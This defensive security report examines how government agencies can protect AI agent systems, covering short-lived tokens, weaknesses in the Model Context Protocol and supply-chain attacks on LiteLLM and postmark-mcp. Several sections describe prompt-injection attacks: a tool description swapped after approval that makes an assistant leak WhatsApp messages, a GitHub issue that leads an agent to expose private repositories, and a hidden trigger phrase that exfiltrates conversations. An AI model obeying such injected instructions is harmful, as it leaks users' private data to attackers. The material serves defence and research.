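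The guidance recommends mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", but mutual TLS cannot ensure this. It proves each side's identity to the other during a connection, but it leaves no signed record of a request that the agency could later show to an auditor. The six agencies separately recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, which can provide such a record.

Products for most of these steps already exist. NIST is considering SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE, software that checks a program before issuing one. OAuth would supply the tokens, and a standard called SCIM could create and remove an agent's identity across several systems. MCP also relies on OAuth, but it leaves authorization optional.

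The joint guidance does not include measurements of how much these controls reduce theft or misuse. The argument for them is based on how they work and on incidents like Drift, where the attackers needed only copied tokens. The controls would not stop the husband's letter, because a manipulated agent still has a valid certificate and registry entry. The agencies also want agents to prove that they are running unmodified code, but the correspondence agent would pass that test too, because the letter changes only its input.

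### A year against fifteen minutes

Suppose an intruder copies the credentials that an agency's orchestration server uses to access eight systems. The stolen credentials could work for up to a year if they are API keys valid for that long, but only for up to 15 minutes if they are 15-minute tokens.

| | Eight one-year keys | Eight 15-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time a stolen copy works | 365 days | 15 minutes |
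| Average time left after a theft at a random moment | About 182 days | 7.5 minutes |
| Credentials issued per year for continuous access | 8 | 280,320 |

The tokens' 15-minute lifetime is 35,040 times shorter than a year, but the risk does not fall by the same factor. The export from Cloudflare took less than four minutes, so one token would have been enough for it. The attacker would have needed other tokens for the days of preparation.

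The Drift attackers stole refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so they might have had no trouble getting new access tokens when the old ones expired. An agency that limits its access tokens to 15 minutes but stores a refresh token valid for a year beside them gets very little protection against a thief who copies both.

An agency can make copied tokens less useful by tying each one to a private key. With a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), the agent has to sign every request with that key, and the token can't be used without it. NIST expects this to prevent many kinds of token theft. The agency would have to keep the private key somewhere an intruder can't copy it, such as a dedicated security chip, because an intruder could otherwise steal both the key and the token.

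These measures don't lock out an attacker who still controls the server. The server must be able to request tokens, so anyone who can run commands on it can request them too, and can get a new one when the old one expires. A security chip doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can have the chip sign requests without seeing the key.

The LiteLLM SQL injection described above let an attacker copy credentials from outside the server. If those credentials had been short-lived, the copies would have expired soon after the agency upgraded. But the command injection, also described above, puts the attacker on the server, where short lifetimes offer no protection until staff disconnect it.

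Short-lived tokens still let the agency intervene during an intrusion. The token service can refuse requests that don't match an open case, and its records show which tokens the server requested. Once staff disable the server's identity, the attacker can't get new tokens, and those already issued expire within 15 minutes. With one-year keys, staff would have to find and cancel all eight at eight different systems, and the attacker could keep using each key until it was cancelled.

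### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has general guidance on protecting tokens but no finished guide for agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk scheduled for November.

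The August blog post draws on those responses to argue that most of the problems are decades old and that agencies should start with existing standards instead of waiting for new ones. Booth (2026) continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and still invites feedback on a rolling basis. The practice guide promised in the concept paper, with working examples from NCCoE's laboratories, has not yet been published.

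The general guidance is further along. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens on 15 September. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens securely.

The public draft of *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) proposed a baseline lifetime for tokens, which could vary where an agency can revoke tokens or detect a compromise. Conformance was voluntary unless a government policy or a contract required it. The controls covered only systems that rely on digitally signed tokens, so they would not have covered plain API keys, which are unsigned and are the weakest common credential.

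### Older systems and agents from elsewhere

The benefits agency's case database may be older than any of these standards. NHIMG, an industry site on machine identities, observes that in mixed environments some tools still require a static API key while others accept short-lived tokens. It also warns that issuing tokens frequently creates more operational work and more failures to handle. If the agency's token service fails, every agent will stop working within 15 minutes.

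If a database accepts only a static key, the agency can put a small program, often called a broker, in front of it. The broker keeps the key on a separate machine, accepts short-lived tokens from the agent and forwards only the kinds of request the agency has approved. An intruder on the orchestration server could still misuse the broker for a while but could not steal the key. The agency would have to block every other route to the database and give the broker the protection that the orchestration server previously needed.

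Broad permissions in old systems are harder to fix. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain further access, and that agents' speed makes existing weaknesses worse. If the case database has only two roles, reader and administrator, even a 15-minute token lets its holder read every file until it expires. The broker would have to restrict access to one claimant's files.

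A registry also covers only the agents its owner knows about. In August 2026, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Without such a system, if a tax office's agent requests a claimant's payment history from the benefits agency, the two agencies have to agree between themselves which certificates to trust and who removes agents no longer in use.

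Claimants may use agents too. NIST's initial project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, and NIST acknowledged in its August post that an organisation may struggle to tell an agent from a person when the user has shared a password with the agent. If a claimant's agent logs in to the benefits website with the claimant's password and changes a bank account, the agency's log will attribute the change only to the claimant.

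## What the Model Context Protocol leaves unprotected

Short-lived tokens and permission checks protect the case files only on the routes that use them. The benefits agency's correspondence agent may reach the mailbox and the case files through MCP, which leaves many such checks optional.

The NSA sheet covers the MCP version dated 25 November 2025, which is no longer current. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) locked the text of the next version on 21 May 2026, the day after the NSA released its sheet, and published it on 28 July. An agency therefore needs to know which version its software uses before it can tell which of the NSA's criticisms still apply.

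### A case-file search over MCP

Under the July version, a search of the case files takes five steps:

1. The client contacts the server. Earlier versions began with a handshake, after which the server could issue a session number for all later messages. Now every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so there is no session to set up.
2. The client asks which tools the server offers. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal definition of the parameters the tool accepts. It also states how long the client may reuse this list before asking again.
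3. The client adds the descriptions to the model's input, next to the caseworker's request and the claimant's letter. The model chooses the search tool and fills in a case number.
4. The client sends the tool's name and the case number to the server. If the server needs something else, such as a confirmation, it returns a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer.
5. The server runs the search and returns the result, which the client adds to the model's input.

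Text from the server reaches the model through both a tool's description and its results. A hostile description can manipulate the model before anyone has used the tool.

### Firm duties for servers, mostly advice for clients

The specification marks requirements with "MUST" and recommendations with "SHOULD", and an implementer may disregard a recommendation for a good reason. Its page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. It only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user the parameters before sending them, check results before the model reads them and keep a log.

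This division of duties is a problem for an agency that connects to a server run by someone else. The operator of a malicious server will ignore the server's duties, and the agency controls only the client, where most protections are optional. Clients are, however, required to treat a server's annotations, which are the operator's claims about how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted.

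*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) counted 275 rules in a mid-2025 version of the specification. Only 59 (21.5%) were unconditional requirements, while 78 were required only in certain set-ups and 138 were recommendations or options. The study also checked the ten official software development kits (SDKs), which contain ready-made code for building clients and servers, and found 1,270 cases in which an SDK did not implement a rule. Its method rated all but five of these as exploitable, so the rating hardly separates dangerous omissions from harmless ones. The SDK maintainers' response is better evidence. They acknowledged 20 of the 26 reports they received from the researchers.

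### What the July version changed

The table compares the NSA's eight concerns with the July specification and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's list of changes.

| Concern | The NSA's criticism | Version of 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Authorization is optional, and the protocol has no way to exchange role-based permissions at the start | Still optional, though a server may list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover |
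| Data serialization | Structured messages can carry code or prompts past weak checks | New limits on schemas that refer to outside addresses; clients still only should check results |
| Approval workflows | A server can gain new abilities after approval without a second approval | Human approval remains a recommendation; a server can put questions to the user only while handling a request |
| Tokens and sessions | Attackers can reuse stolen tokens and session numbers, and the protocol sets no rules for expiry or revocation | No protocol sessions; clients must not reuse credentials with another login server; no new rule on token lifetimes |
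| Misconfiguration | Developers repurpose a harmless server for sensitive data without isolating it | No new isolation between servers or tasks |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Implementations and models interpret the same message differently | New standards proposals need a matching conformance test, which does not affect variation between models |
| Audit logs | Many implementations log little or nothing | Standard field names help staff follow a request across systems; client logging remains a recommendation |
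| Denial of service | Floods of prompts, malformed inputs or recursive tasks exhaust a server | Gateways can limit traffic by tool name without reading the message body |

Authorization is still optional in the July version, as the vendor IntuitionLabs also notes, so the NSA's most basic complaint remains unresolved. Government agencies have to turn on authorization themselves and refuse servers that do not support it.

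Removing sessions stops an attacker from posing as the client with a stolen session number. But some tools need to remember things between calls, so their servers now issue a handle, such as a number for a half-written reply, which the model passes back with the next call. The specification recommends checking the caller's right to that handle every time. A server that skips this check makes the same mistake as in Langflow's ownership flaw.

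Akamai, which sells security products, credits the July version with ending protocol-level session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but warns that developers must now build the missing boundaries themselves. A new feature also lets servers display interactive pages inside an AI application, and Akamai expects attackers to misuse it, for example to phish for passwords.

Sampling, one of the older features that will remain for a while, lets a server ask the client's model to generate text, which gives a hostile server a direct way to prompt that model. The project has deprecated sampling but will keep it working for at least twelve months (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Agencies that don't need it should turn it off now.

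### A tool description that changes after approval

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how a poisoned description can misuse a tool on a different server. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the user had connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server that the attacker controlled. The NSA sheet outlines the attack:

1. The second server offers a tool with a harmless description, and the user approves it.
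2. After the second use, the server replaces the description with one that contains malicious instructions.
3. The model reads the new description and follows it, using the trusted WhatsApp server to fetch the user's messages and expose them to the attacker.

The WhatsApp server worked as intended, and its own descriptions did not change. WhatsApp's encryption did not help because the assistant had legitimate access to readable messages. At the benefits agency, a postcode-lookup server with no access to the case files could attack them in the same way.

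Invariant Labs calls changing a tool's description after approval a "rug pull". The specification recommends but does not require that a server notify clients when its list of tools changes, and Yang, Bai and Lu found that the official Python SDK did not send the notice. Under the July version, clients must also subscribe to these notices. The specification now forbids servers from varying their set of tools as a side effect of earlier requests, but an attacker can ignore this rule.

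A more dependable defence is for the client to store a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved tool description and schema. If either changes, the client withholds the tool until somebody has reviewed the new text. This stops a silent replacement but not a description that was malicious from the start. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that instructs the model to send the whole conversation to the attacker when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". Trying the tool once may not trigger this instruction, so reviewers have to read the full description.

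Asking the user to approve each tool call may not help if the approval screen hides important details. When Invariant Labs tested the coding agent Cursor, the confirmation window did not show the full tool input, which included a stolen SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines.

### Name collisions, broad access and MCP Inspector

Suppose the benefits agency connects a case-file server and a public legal database, and both offer a tool called "search". The specification doesn't require tool names to be unique across servers. If the client confuses the two tools, it could send a claimant's details to the legal database or use the database's answer in place of the case file. The NSA also reports that some orchestrators automatically look up tool names in public registries or local modules. Attackers exploited this by giving their own code a matching name, and the orchestrator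 loaded that code.

The specification recommends prefixing each tool name with a server identifier. The agency should choose the identifier itself, because two servers can give themselves the same name. A prefix such as "casefiles" then always refers to the server that staff assigned to it.

The GitHub case involved permissions that were too broad. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read and write in code repositories, and the user had granted it access to both public and private ones. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that needed no malicious or compromised tools, although the NSA attributes the danger to such tools. The attacker posted an issue (a public report or request) containing malicious instructions. When the user's agent read the issue, it followed the instructions and leaked data from private repositories. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*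 confirms that the attack used prompt injection rather than a bug in the server.

A credential limited to the public repository would have prevented access to the private data. In August 2025, GitHub added a different safeguard, which scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and keys (GitHub, 2025). It isn't designed to detect other sensitive information, such as a claimant's medical history or a confidential document.

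A similar theft can also combine tools from several harmless servers. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, give the example of an assistant that reads a malicious social media post, opens a local file containing API keys and emails it to the attacker, with each tool doing its normal job. They examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers and found that 370 of the servers (27.2%) had tools that could take part in such an attack. An agency that reviews servers one at a time could approve all three servers in the example and still end up with Willison's lethal trifecta.

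The NSA's last case was an ordinary software flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers under development. Inspector accepted unverified input, so an attacker could use crafted messages to run code on the machine running it (CVE-2025-49596). Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, but an agency that checks only its production servers could miss an old copy on a developer's workstation, which may also hold credentials for those servers.

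### Attack rates with and without MCP

Two studies reached opposite overall results when they compared MCP with function calling, in which developers connect tools to the model directly through its programming interface.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), which the NSA cites, tested 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, using the same tools and malicious texts with and without MCP. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested 3,250 scenarios on seven models, using finance and healthcare tools in their default configurations.

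| Study | Attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot | Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |
| Gasmi and colleagues | Attacks on the model | 59% | 68.28% |
| Gasmi and colleagues | Attacks on the surrounding software | 87.98% | 57% |
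| Gasmi and colleagues | Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

Maloyan and Namiot's overall figure for MCP includes attacks through sampling, which succeeded 67.2% of the time and have no equivalent in function calling. The simple average success rate for the other three attack types still rises from 26.4% with function calling to 53.7% with MCP.

Gasmi and colleagues' overall figures match the plain averages of the two categories above them, so they give each kind of attack equal weight. At the rates for those categories, MCP is the worse choice if more than about 77% of attacks target the model. The benefits agency could well face such a mix, since anyone can send it a letter but few people can tamper with the traffic between its servers. MCP did worse against attacks on the model in both studies.

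The size of the difference is less certain. Gasmi and colleagues report that simple attacks succeeded 56% of the time with function calling and 60% with MCP, but elsewhere they give 45.3% and 38.7%, which reverses the order. Their longest attack chains succeeded 91% to 96% of the time under both designs. Maloyan and Namiot studied the December 2024 specification, which has since changed several times. The models tested are also old, so none of these percentages predicts how often an attack would succeed today.

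### The NSA's remedies at the benefits agency

The NSA advises organisations to choose servers that are still maintained, because the MCP project has archived many popular ones. For private data, it prefers servers that run locally. A local server keeps claimants' records inside the agency's network, but its code also runs there, so the agency has to sandbox that code.

MCP clients can discover new tools while running. The NSA urges caution with this unless the organisation checks the tools' origin or authorization, and suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. Under this advice, the correspondence agent would load tools only from a list of approved servers, and the postcode lookup would run in a separate agent without access to the case files.

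Maloyan and Namiot's results support connecting fewer servers. When one server was compromised, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time if it was the only server connected, 58.4% if there were two in total and 78.3% if there were five. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks only from 61.3% to 47.2%.

The NSA also recommends validating every parameter against a schema and against its context. A schema can require a case number to have eight digits, but only a context check can catch the husband using his former wife's number. In the NSA's example, a mathematics tool receives a calculation that looks valid, while an attacker uses a separate "context" parameter to make the tool read or write files. The layer should not forward a parameter of unknown origin to another tool.

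Agencies should treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if staff have vetted the tool. The NSA suggests checking the output's length, scanning it for forbidden words and looking for hidden instructions. These filters can miss a reworded attack, as Microsoft's classifier did with EchoLeak, and the NSA cautions that security proxies built for MCP are still immature. Agencies can restrict tool results to fixed fields too, so that a case-file search, for example, could return only the payment date and amount.

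The NSA wants regular network scans for MCP servers that require no login, run outdated software, lack approval or have uncontrolled internet connections. Servers can change ports, so staff should compare each scan with the last. A scan will not find a server that communicates with its client inside one computer, because that server needs no network port. To find such servers, an agency also has to inspect the software and MCP configuration files on employees' machines.

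### What a signed message proves

MCP relies on TLS, the encryption used for secure websites, to protect messages in transit. TLS protects one connection at a time. If a gateway decrypts a message and forwards it over another connection, the final recipient can't tell from TLS whether the gateway changed it. The NSA therefore recommends signing sensitive messages themselves. A request to change a claimant's address could work like this:

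1. The client adds the current time and a random number to the request, then signs all of it.
2. The case-file server checks the signature. If anything between them has altered the address, the check fails.
3. The server rejects the request if it is too old. Someone who recorded it cannot send it again next year, after the claimant has moved, to restore the old address.
4. The server also rejects a random number it has already seen, which stops a copy sent within the time limit.

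If the sender's key is safe, these checks establish who sent the message and whether it arrived unchanged, but not whether its contents are harmless. The husband's letter would reach the model with a valid signature from the mail server, because that server did send it. The attacker's server in the WhatsApp case could also sign its malicious description.

Maloyan and Namiot tested signing as part of AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol. AttestMCP also certifies which features a server may use, labels prompts that come from servers and asks the user before data passes from one server to another. Together these measures lowered the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used harmful content that a legitimate server had retrieved.

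The experiment can't show how much signing contributed, and isolation may account for much of the improvement. In a separate comparison, blocking all data flow between servers reduced cross-server attacks to 8.7%, the same rate reported for AttestMCP, but agents' task completion fell from 94.2% to 61.8%. Asking the user before allowing data flow, which is AttestMCP's default, kept completion at 87.4% but left the attack rate at 31.7%. An agency should not expect both an 8.7% attack rate and an 87.4% completion rate. The researchers also assumed that users read each permission request carefully, and did not test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

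The extension typically added 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the server's certificate, so speed is not much of an obstacle. Its signatures use HMAC, in which the sender and recipient share one secret key. Because either of them could have produced a given signature, it can't prove to an auditor which one did, whereas a private-key signature could.

Both the client and the server also have to support signing. The July version's list of changes does not include signing, so the agency can't expect signatures from an outside supplier, though it can introduce them between its own clients and servers. AttestMCP has a permissive mode that accepts unsigned messages with a warning. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that if most servers remain unsigned, users will stay in this mode and lose the benefit of signing.

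### Where the maintainers place responsibility

The Model Context Protocol project (2025) states in its November 2025 specification that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and asks implementers to build consent, access controls and data protection into their applications.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the maintainers accept reports of flaws in the specification and official SDKs, including authorization bypasses, session hijacking and leaked tokens. They do not promise to protect a client and server from each other when the client starts the server on the same computer and the two communicate through standard input and output (stdio). Such a server can already execute code once it is running, and it may have the same privileges as the client. Anyone who wants to limit those privileges has to do so separately.

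Anthropic gave a similar answer when the security company OX Security challenged this design in January 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic replied that it believes the design "does represent a secure default". LangChain, whose library OX had also examined, said the application's author was responsible for checking untrusted input. OX reported 7,374 vulnerable public servers, so many operators had evidently not taken the precautions left to them.

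The maintainers are right that no message format can restrict a program once a user has started it with full privileges. Their argument is weaker for changed descriptions and missing authorization, because the protocol could require safer defaults for both. Maloyan and Namiot want the specification to require certified capabilities, origin labels and boundaries between servers. The NSA also calls for clearer protocol specifications.

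For now, the benefits agency can put some of these requirements into its contracts, so that suppliers must support the July version, turn authorization on, and give notice before changing a tool's description or permissions. The agency's own client should still check each description, because a compromised supplier may not know that a description has changed.

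## Third-party tools and packages

A supplier can change a tool's code without changing the description the benefits agency approved, so checking descriptions is not enough. The agency also has to know whose code its orchestration layer runs and whether that code has changed since its staff tested it.

### How outside code gets in

Much third-party code enters an application when developers build it. An installer such as pip downloads LangGraph, LiteLLM and other libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry, along with the libraries they depend on. An agency can therefore run LiteLLM without anyone there having chosen it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists agent frameworks, MCP servers and orchestration tools as examples of products that may install the library as a dependency.

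The orchestration layer can also download third-party code while it is running. Developers often start an MCP server with a command that downloads the newest version from a registry and runs it immediately, so the code that handles claimants' mail may differ from the code that staff tested. A hosted service runs on the supplier's machines, and the agency sees only its own requests and the results.

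ASD's ACSC and its partners list four ways in which third-party components create risk:

- **Look-alike names.** An attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under a legitimate name or a similar one, which the agencies call squatting.
- **Insecure components.** Developers add a component that has a vulnerability, or make a mistake in configuring it.
- **Misdirected requests.** A user or system sends a request to the wrong place, as when two MCP servers offer tools with the same name.
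- **Dynamic loading.** A tool or agent loads new packages as it runs, including code that nobody has reviewed.

The harm a compromised component can do depends on how much the system trusts it and what it is allowed to do. The six agencies warn that such components can be very hard to detect because agent systems offer so little transparency. Their list does not clearly cover the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, in which attackers published malware under the real project's name.

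### The LiteLLM package in March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM's package had nothing to do with the flaws in its gateway server. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace it to the company's automated build system:

1. The build system ran a security scanner called Trivy and did not fix its version. After attackers compromised Trivy, the system fetched and ran the compromised copy.
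2. Every step of the build shared one environment, which held long-lived publishing credentials. The scanner could read them, although it had no use for them.
3. The attackers used a stolen credential to upload version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They did not touch the main source code on GitHub, so a reviewer who read it there would have found nothing wrong.

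The malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that does not belong to LiteLLM. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the code ran when a program imported any part of the package. Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file, which Python processes every time it starts, so programs that never used LiteLLM could trigger the malware.

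Engineers discovered the malware because a bug in it started an endless chain of processes that crashed their machines. Trend Micro, a security vendor, thinks the malware might still be collecting secrets if it had been better written.

LiteLLM says the malicious packages were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report after 1 hour 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible because PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, while all installs of LiteLLM, normally about 1,700 a minute, would total only 68,000 in 40 minutes. An agency checking its old build records should use the longer period or, better still, the one in LiteLLM's advice to users, which runs until 16:00 UTC.

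The number of downloads does not equal the number of victims, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs did not specify a version, so they received the newest release by default. Customers who ran the official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with fixed dependencies, were safe.

### A malicious release with a valid signature

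After March, LiteLLM adopted short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its Docker images so that users could verify where a release came from. On 21 October 2026, the company's own pipeline, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to an orchestration system. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a platform the company used to run agents. Staff removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave access to everything there.

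The attacker then collected two engineers' tokens, disabled the protections on the release repository and pointed it at malicious code. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Approval normally required an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster.

The package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and the Docker images were available for almost an hour longer. The security company Wiz estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

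LiteLLM's official Docker image was the safe choice in March, but in October it also carried the malware, and only agencies that had stayed on an earlier version avoided it. Checking the image's signature would not have caught the malware, because the signature proved only that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the image.

### A server that copied every email

Postmark sends email for other companies' applications. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, publishes the code for postmark-mcp, an MCP server that lets an AI assistant send email through Postmark, on GitHub. According to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, someone copied the code, added a line and published it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

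The publisher of the Postmark-MCP package, who used the name "phanpak", first released fifteen versions that worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added a line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's first publication to 15 September. If that is right, the package had a clean record of only two days before the malicious release.

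Human approval would not have caught this. If the benefits agency had used the package, the server would have added the hidden recipient after a caseworker had read the draft reply, checked the claimant's address and approved the tool call. Postmark would have sent the copy along with the real message, so the agency's firewall would have detected only the usual connection.

The security company Koi found the backdoor when its automated monitoring flagged a change in the package's behaviour. It published its report on 25 September, eight days after the malicious release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week and assumed that hundreds of developers had built the server into their work. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of 1,643 downloads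 before the package disappeared, which is consistent with it being available for little more than a week. The emails at risk included password resets, invoices and customer data.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the publisher then deleted the package from npm. Deletion stops new downloads, but installed copies keep forwarding mail until someone removes them.

### What each remedy can detect

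The joint guidance recommends most of the controls in the table. PyPI recommends locking versions with hashes and waiting before installing new releases. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file is altered.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of approved components | A package from an unknown publisher, such as postmark-mcp on npm | A bad release from an approved publisher, such as LiteLLM |
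| Fixed version with a hash | Any file that differs from the one staff tested | Malicious code that was already in the tested file |
| Waiting period before installing | Attacks that others discover within the period | Attacks that take longer to discover |
| Allow list of tools and versions | A call to a tool or version that nobody approved | Harmful behaviour by an approved tool |
| Neutral tool descriptions | Wording that steers the model towards one tool | Harmful code behind a plain description |
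| Software bill of materials | Products that contain a component already known to be bad | Malware that nobody has reported yet |

A registry entry should record the component's name and publisher. For postmark-mcp, that means asking ActiveCampaign whether it publishes the npm package. However, someone must first add the server to the registry, and Koi co-founder Idan Dardikman told ITPro that such servers do not appear in any asset inventory and do not go through vendor risk assessments.

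Pinning a package's version number without a hash does not guarantee which file will be installed. Until July 2026, someone with a project's publishing credentials could add a new file to an old release on PyPI, and an installer asked for that version might have taken the new file. Seth Larson of PyPI, whom Willison quotes, knew of no case in which attackers had used this method. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, but newer releases can still receive them, so the hash remains necessary. PyPI also cautions that the command "pip freeze" records version numbers but no hashes.

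Waiting three days before installing new releases would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI removed within hours, but not postmark-mcp. Waiting also delays security fixes, and attackers were exploiting Langflow 20 hours after its March advisory. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate therefore skip the waiting period for security updates. An agency that sets its own period needs the same exception and someone to watch for updates that qualify.

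The allow list has to be in the tool-execution code, so that a call to any unlisted tool fails regardless of the model's output. This could prevent one of the six agencies' scenarios, in which a group of agents gets stuck replanning its work, one of them picks a malicious third-party tool, and the tool's output compromises a second agent. Among approved tools, models are more likely to choose those with persuasive descriptions, so the benefits agency could write its own neutral ones, such as "sends one email to one address", and discard a supplier's claim that its tool is the most reliable available.

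### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. SBOMs are mainly useful for finding a component quickly. On 24 March, an agency with an SBOM for each product could have searched for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 across all its products, including those that contained the library only as a dependency of another component.

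The joint guidance refers buyers to CISA's 2025 minimum elements for an SBOM, a draft that was open for comment until 3 October 2025 (CISA, 2025). The draft added four items to the 2021 list: the component's hash, its licence, the name of the tool that generated the SBOM, and the generation context, which records whether the SBOM was generated from source code, the build or the finished product.

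A final version has since replaced the 2025 draft. ASD's ACSC (2026) lists ten new elements in it, including the SBOM author's signature and separate fields for a hash and the algorithm that produced it. Cybeats, an SBOM software vendor, counts 17 fields in all. A contract that still cites the draft would require fewer elements.

The new fields make an SBOM easier to check, but an SBOM only identifies components and does not show whether they are safe. An entry for LiteLLM 1.107.0 could have been complete, signed and correct while listing the hash of the malicious file. An SBOM made at build time also omits any package that a tool downloads later.

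The most serious limit is that an agency can't hash a hosted program on someone else's server to check whether the supplier's list is still accurate, even though the 2026 elements also apply to hosted services and a supplier can provide a list. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers without customers installing anything, and a harmful change could arrive the same way. If ActiveCampaign's attackers had added the blind copy to a hosted version of the mail server, the tool's name, description and parameters could all have stayed the same, along with every entry in the agency's inventory.

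An agency using a hosted tool has to limit what it sends and rely on its own records of each call and on what the supplier has agreed to disclose. If the data is too sensitive for that, the agency can run its own copy of the tool, fixed at one version.

### What automated audits find

Agencies can also scan the code for flaws before deploying it. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a free scanner that reads Python code and configuration files without running them. It looks for paths from untrusted input to dangerous operations, for exposed credentials and for MCP settings that grant too much access. It can also connect to a running MCP server and check its tool descriptions for hidden instructions.

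*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by attacking the agent. Its system maps an agent's components, known weaknesses and built-in protections, then looks for routes from something an outsider controls to something dangerous. For each route, a language model writes a test attack and hides it in a realistic task of up to five turns. The system reports a flaw only if the agent actually does something forbidden.

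| Test | Tool | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 known flaws in 22 samples | Agent Audit | 40 | 6 |
| 42 known flaws in 22 samples | Semgrep | 10 | 0 |
| 42 known flaws in 22 samples | Bandit | 11 | 0 |
| 20 known flaws in OpenClaw | AgentLens | 15 | 0 |
| 20 known flaws in OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 alone, three runs | 0, 2 and 2 | Not stated |
| Langflow, total number of flaws unknown | AgentLens | 11 | Not stated |
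| Langflow, total number of flaws unknown | AgentFuzz | 3 | Not stated |
| Langflow, total number of flaws unknown | Agent Audit | 0 | Not stated |

Semgrep and Bandit are general code scanners, and AgentFuzz is an earlier tool that tests agents with single prompts. The general scanners did badly on the first test partly because 10 of its 42 flaws were in MCP configuration, which neither scanner covers. Bandit's published counts add up to 37 flaws, not 42, so its result may be incomplete.

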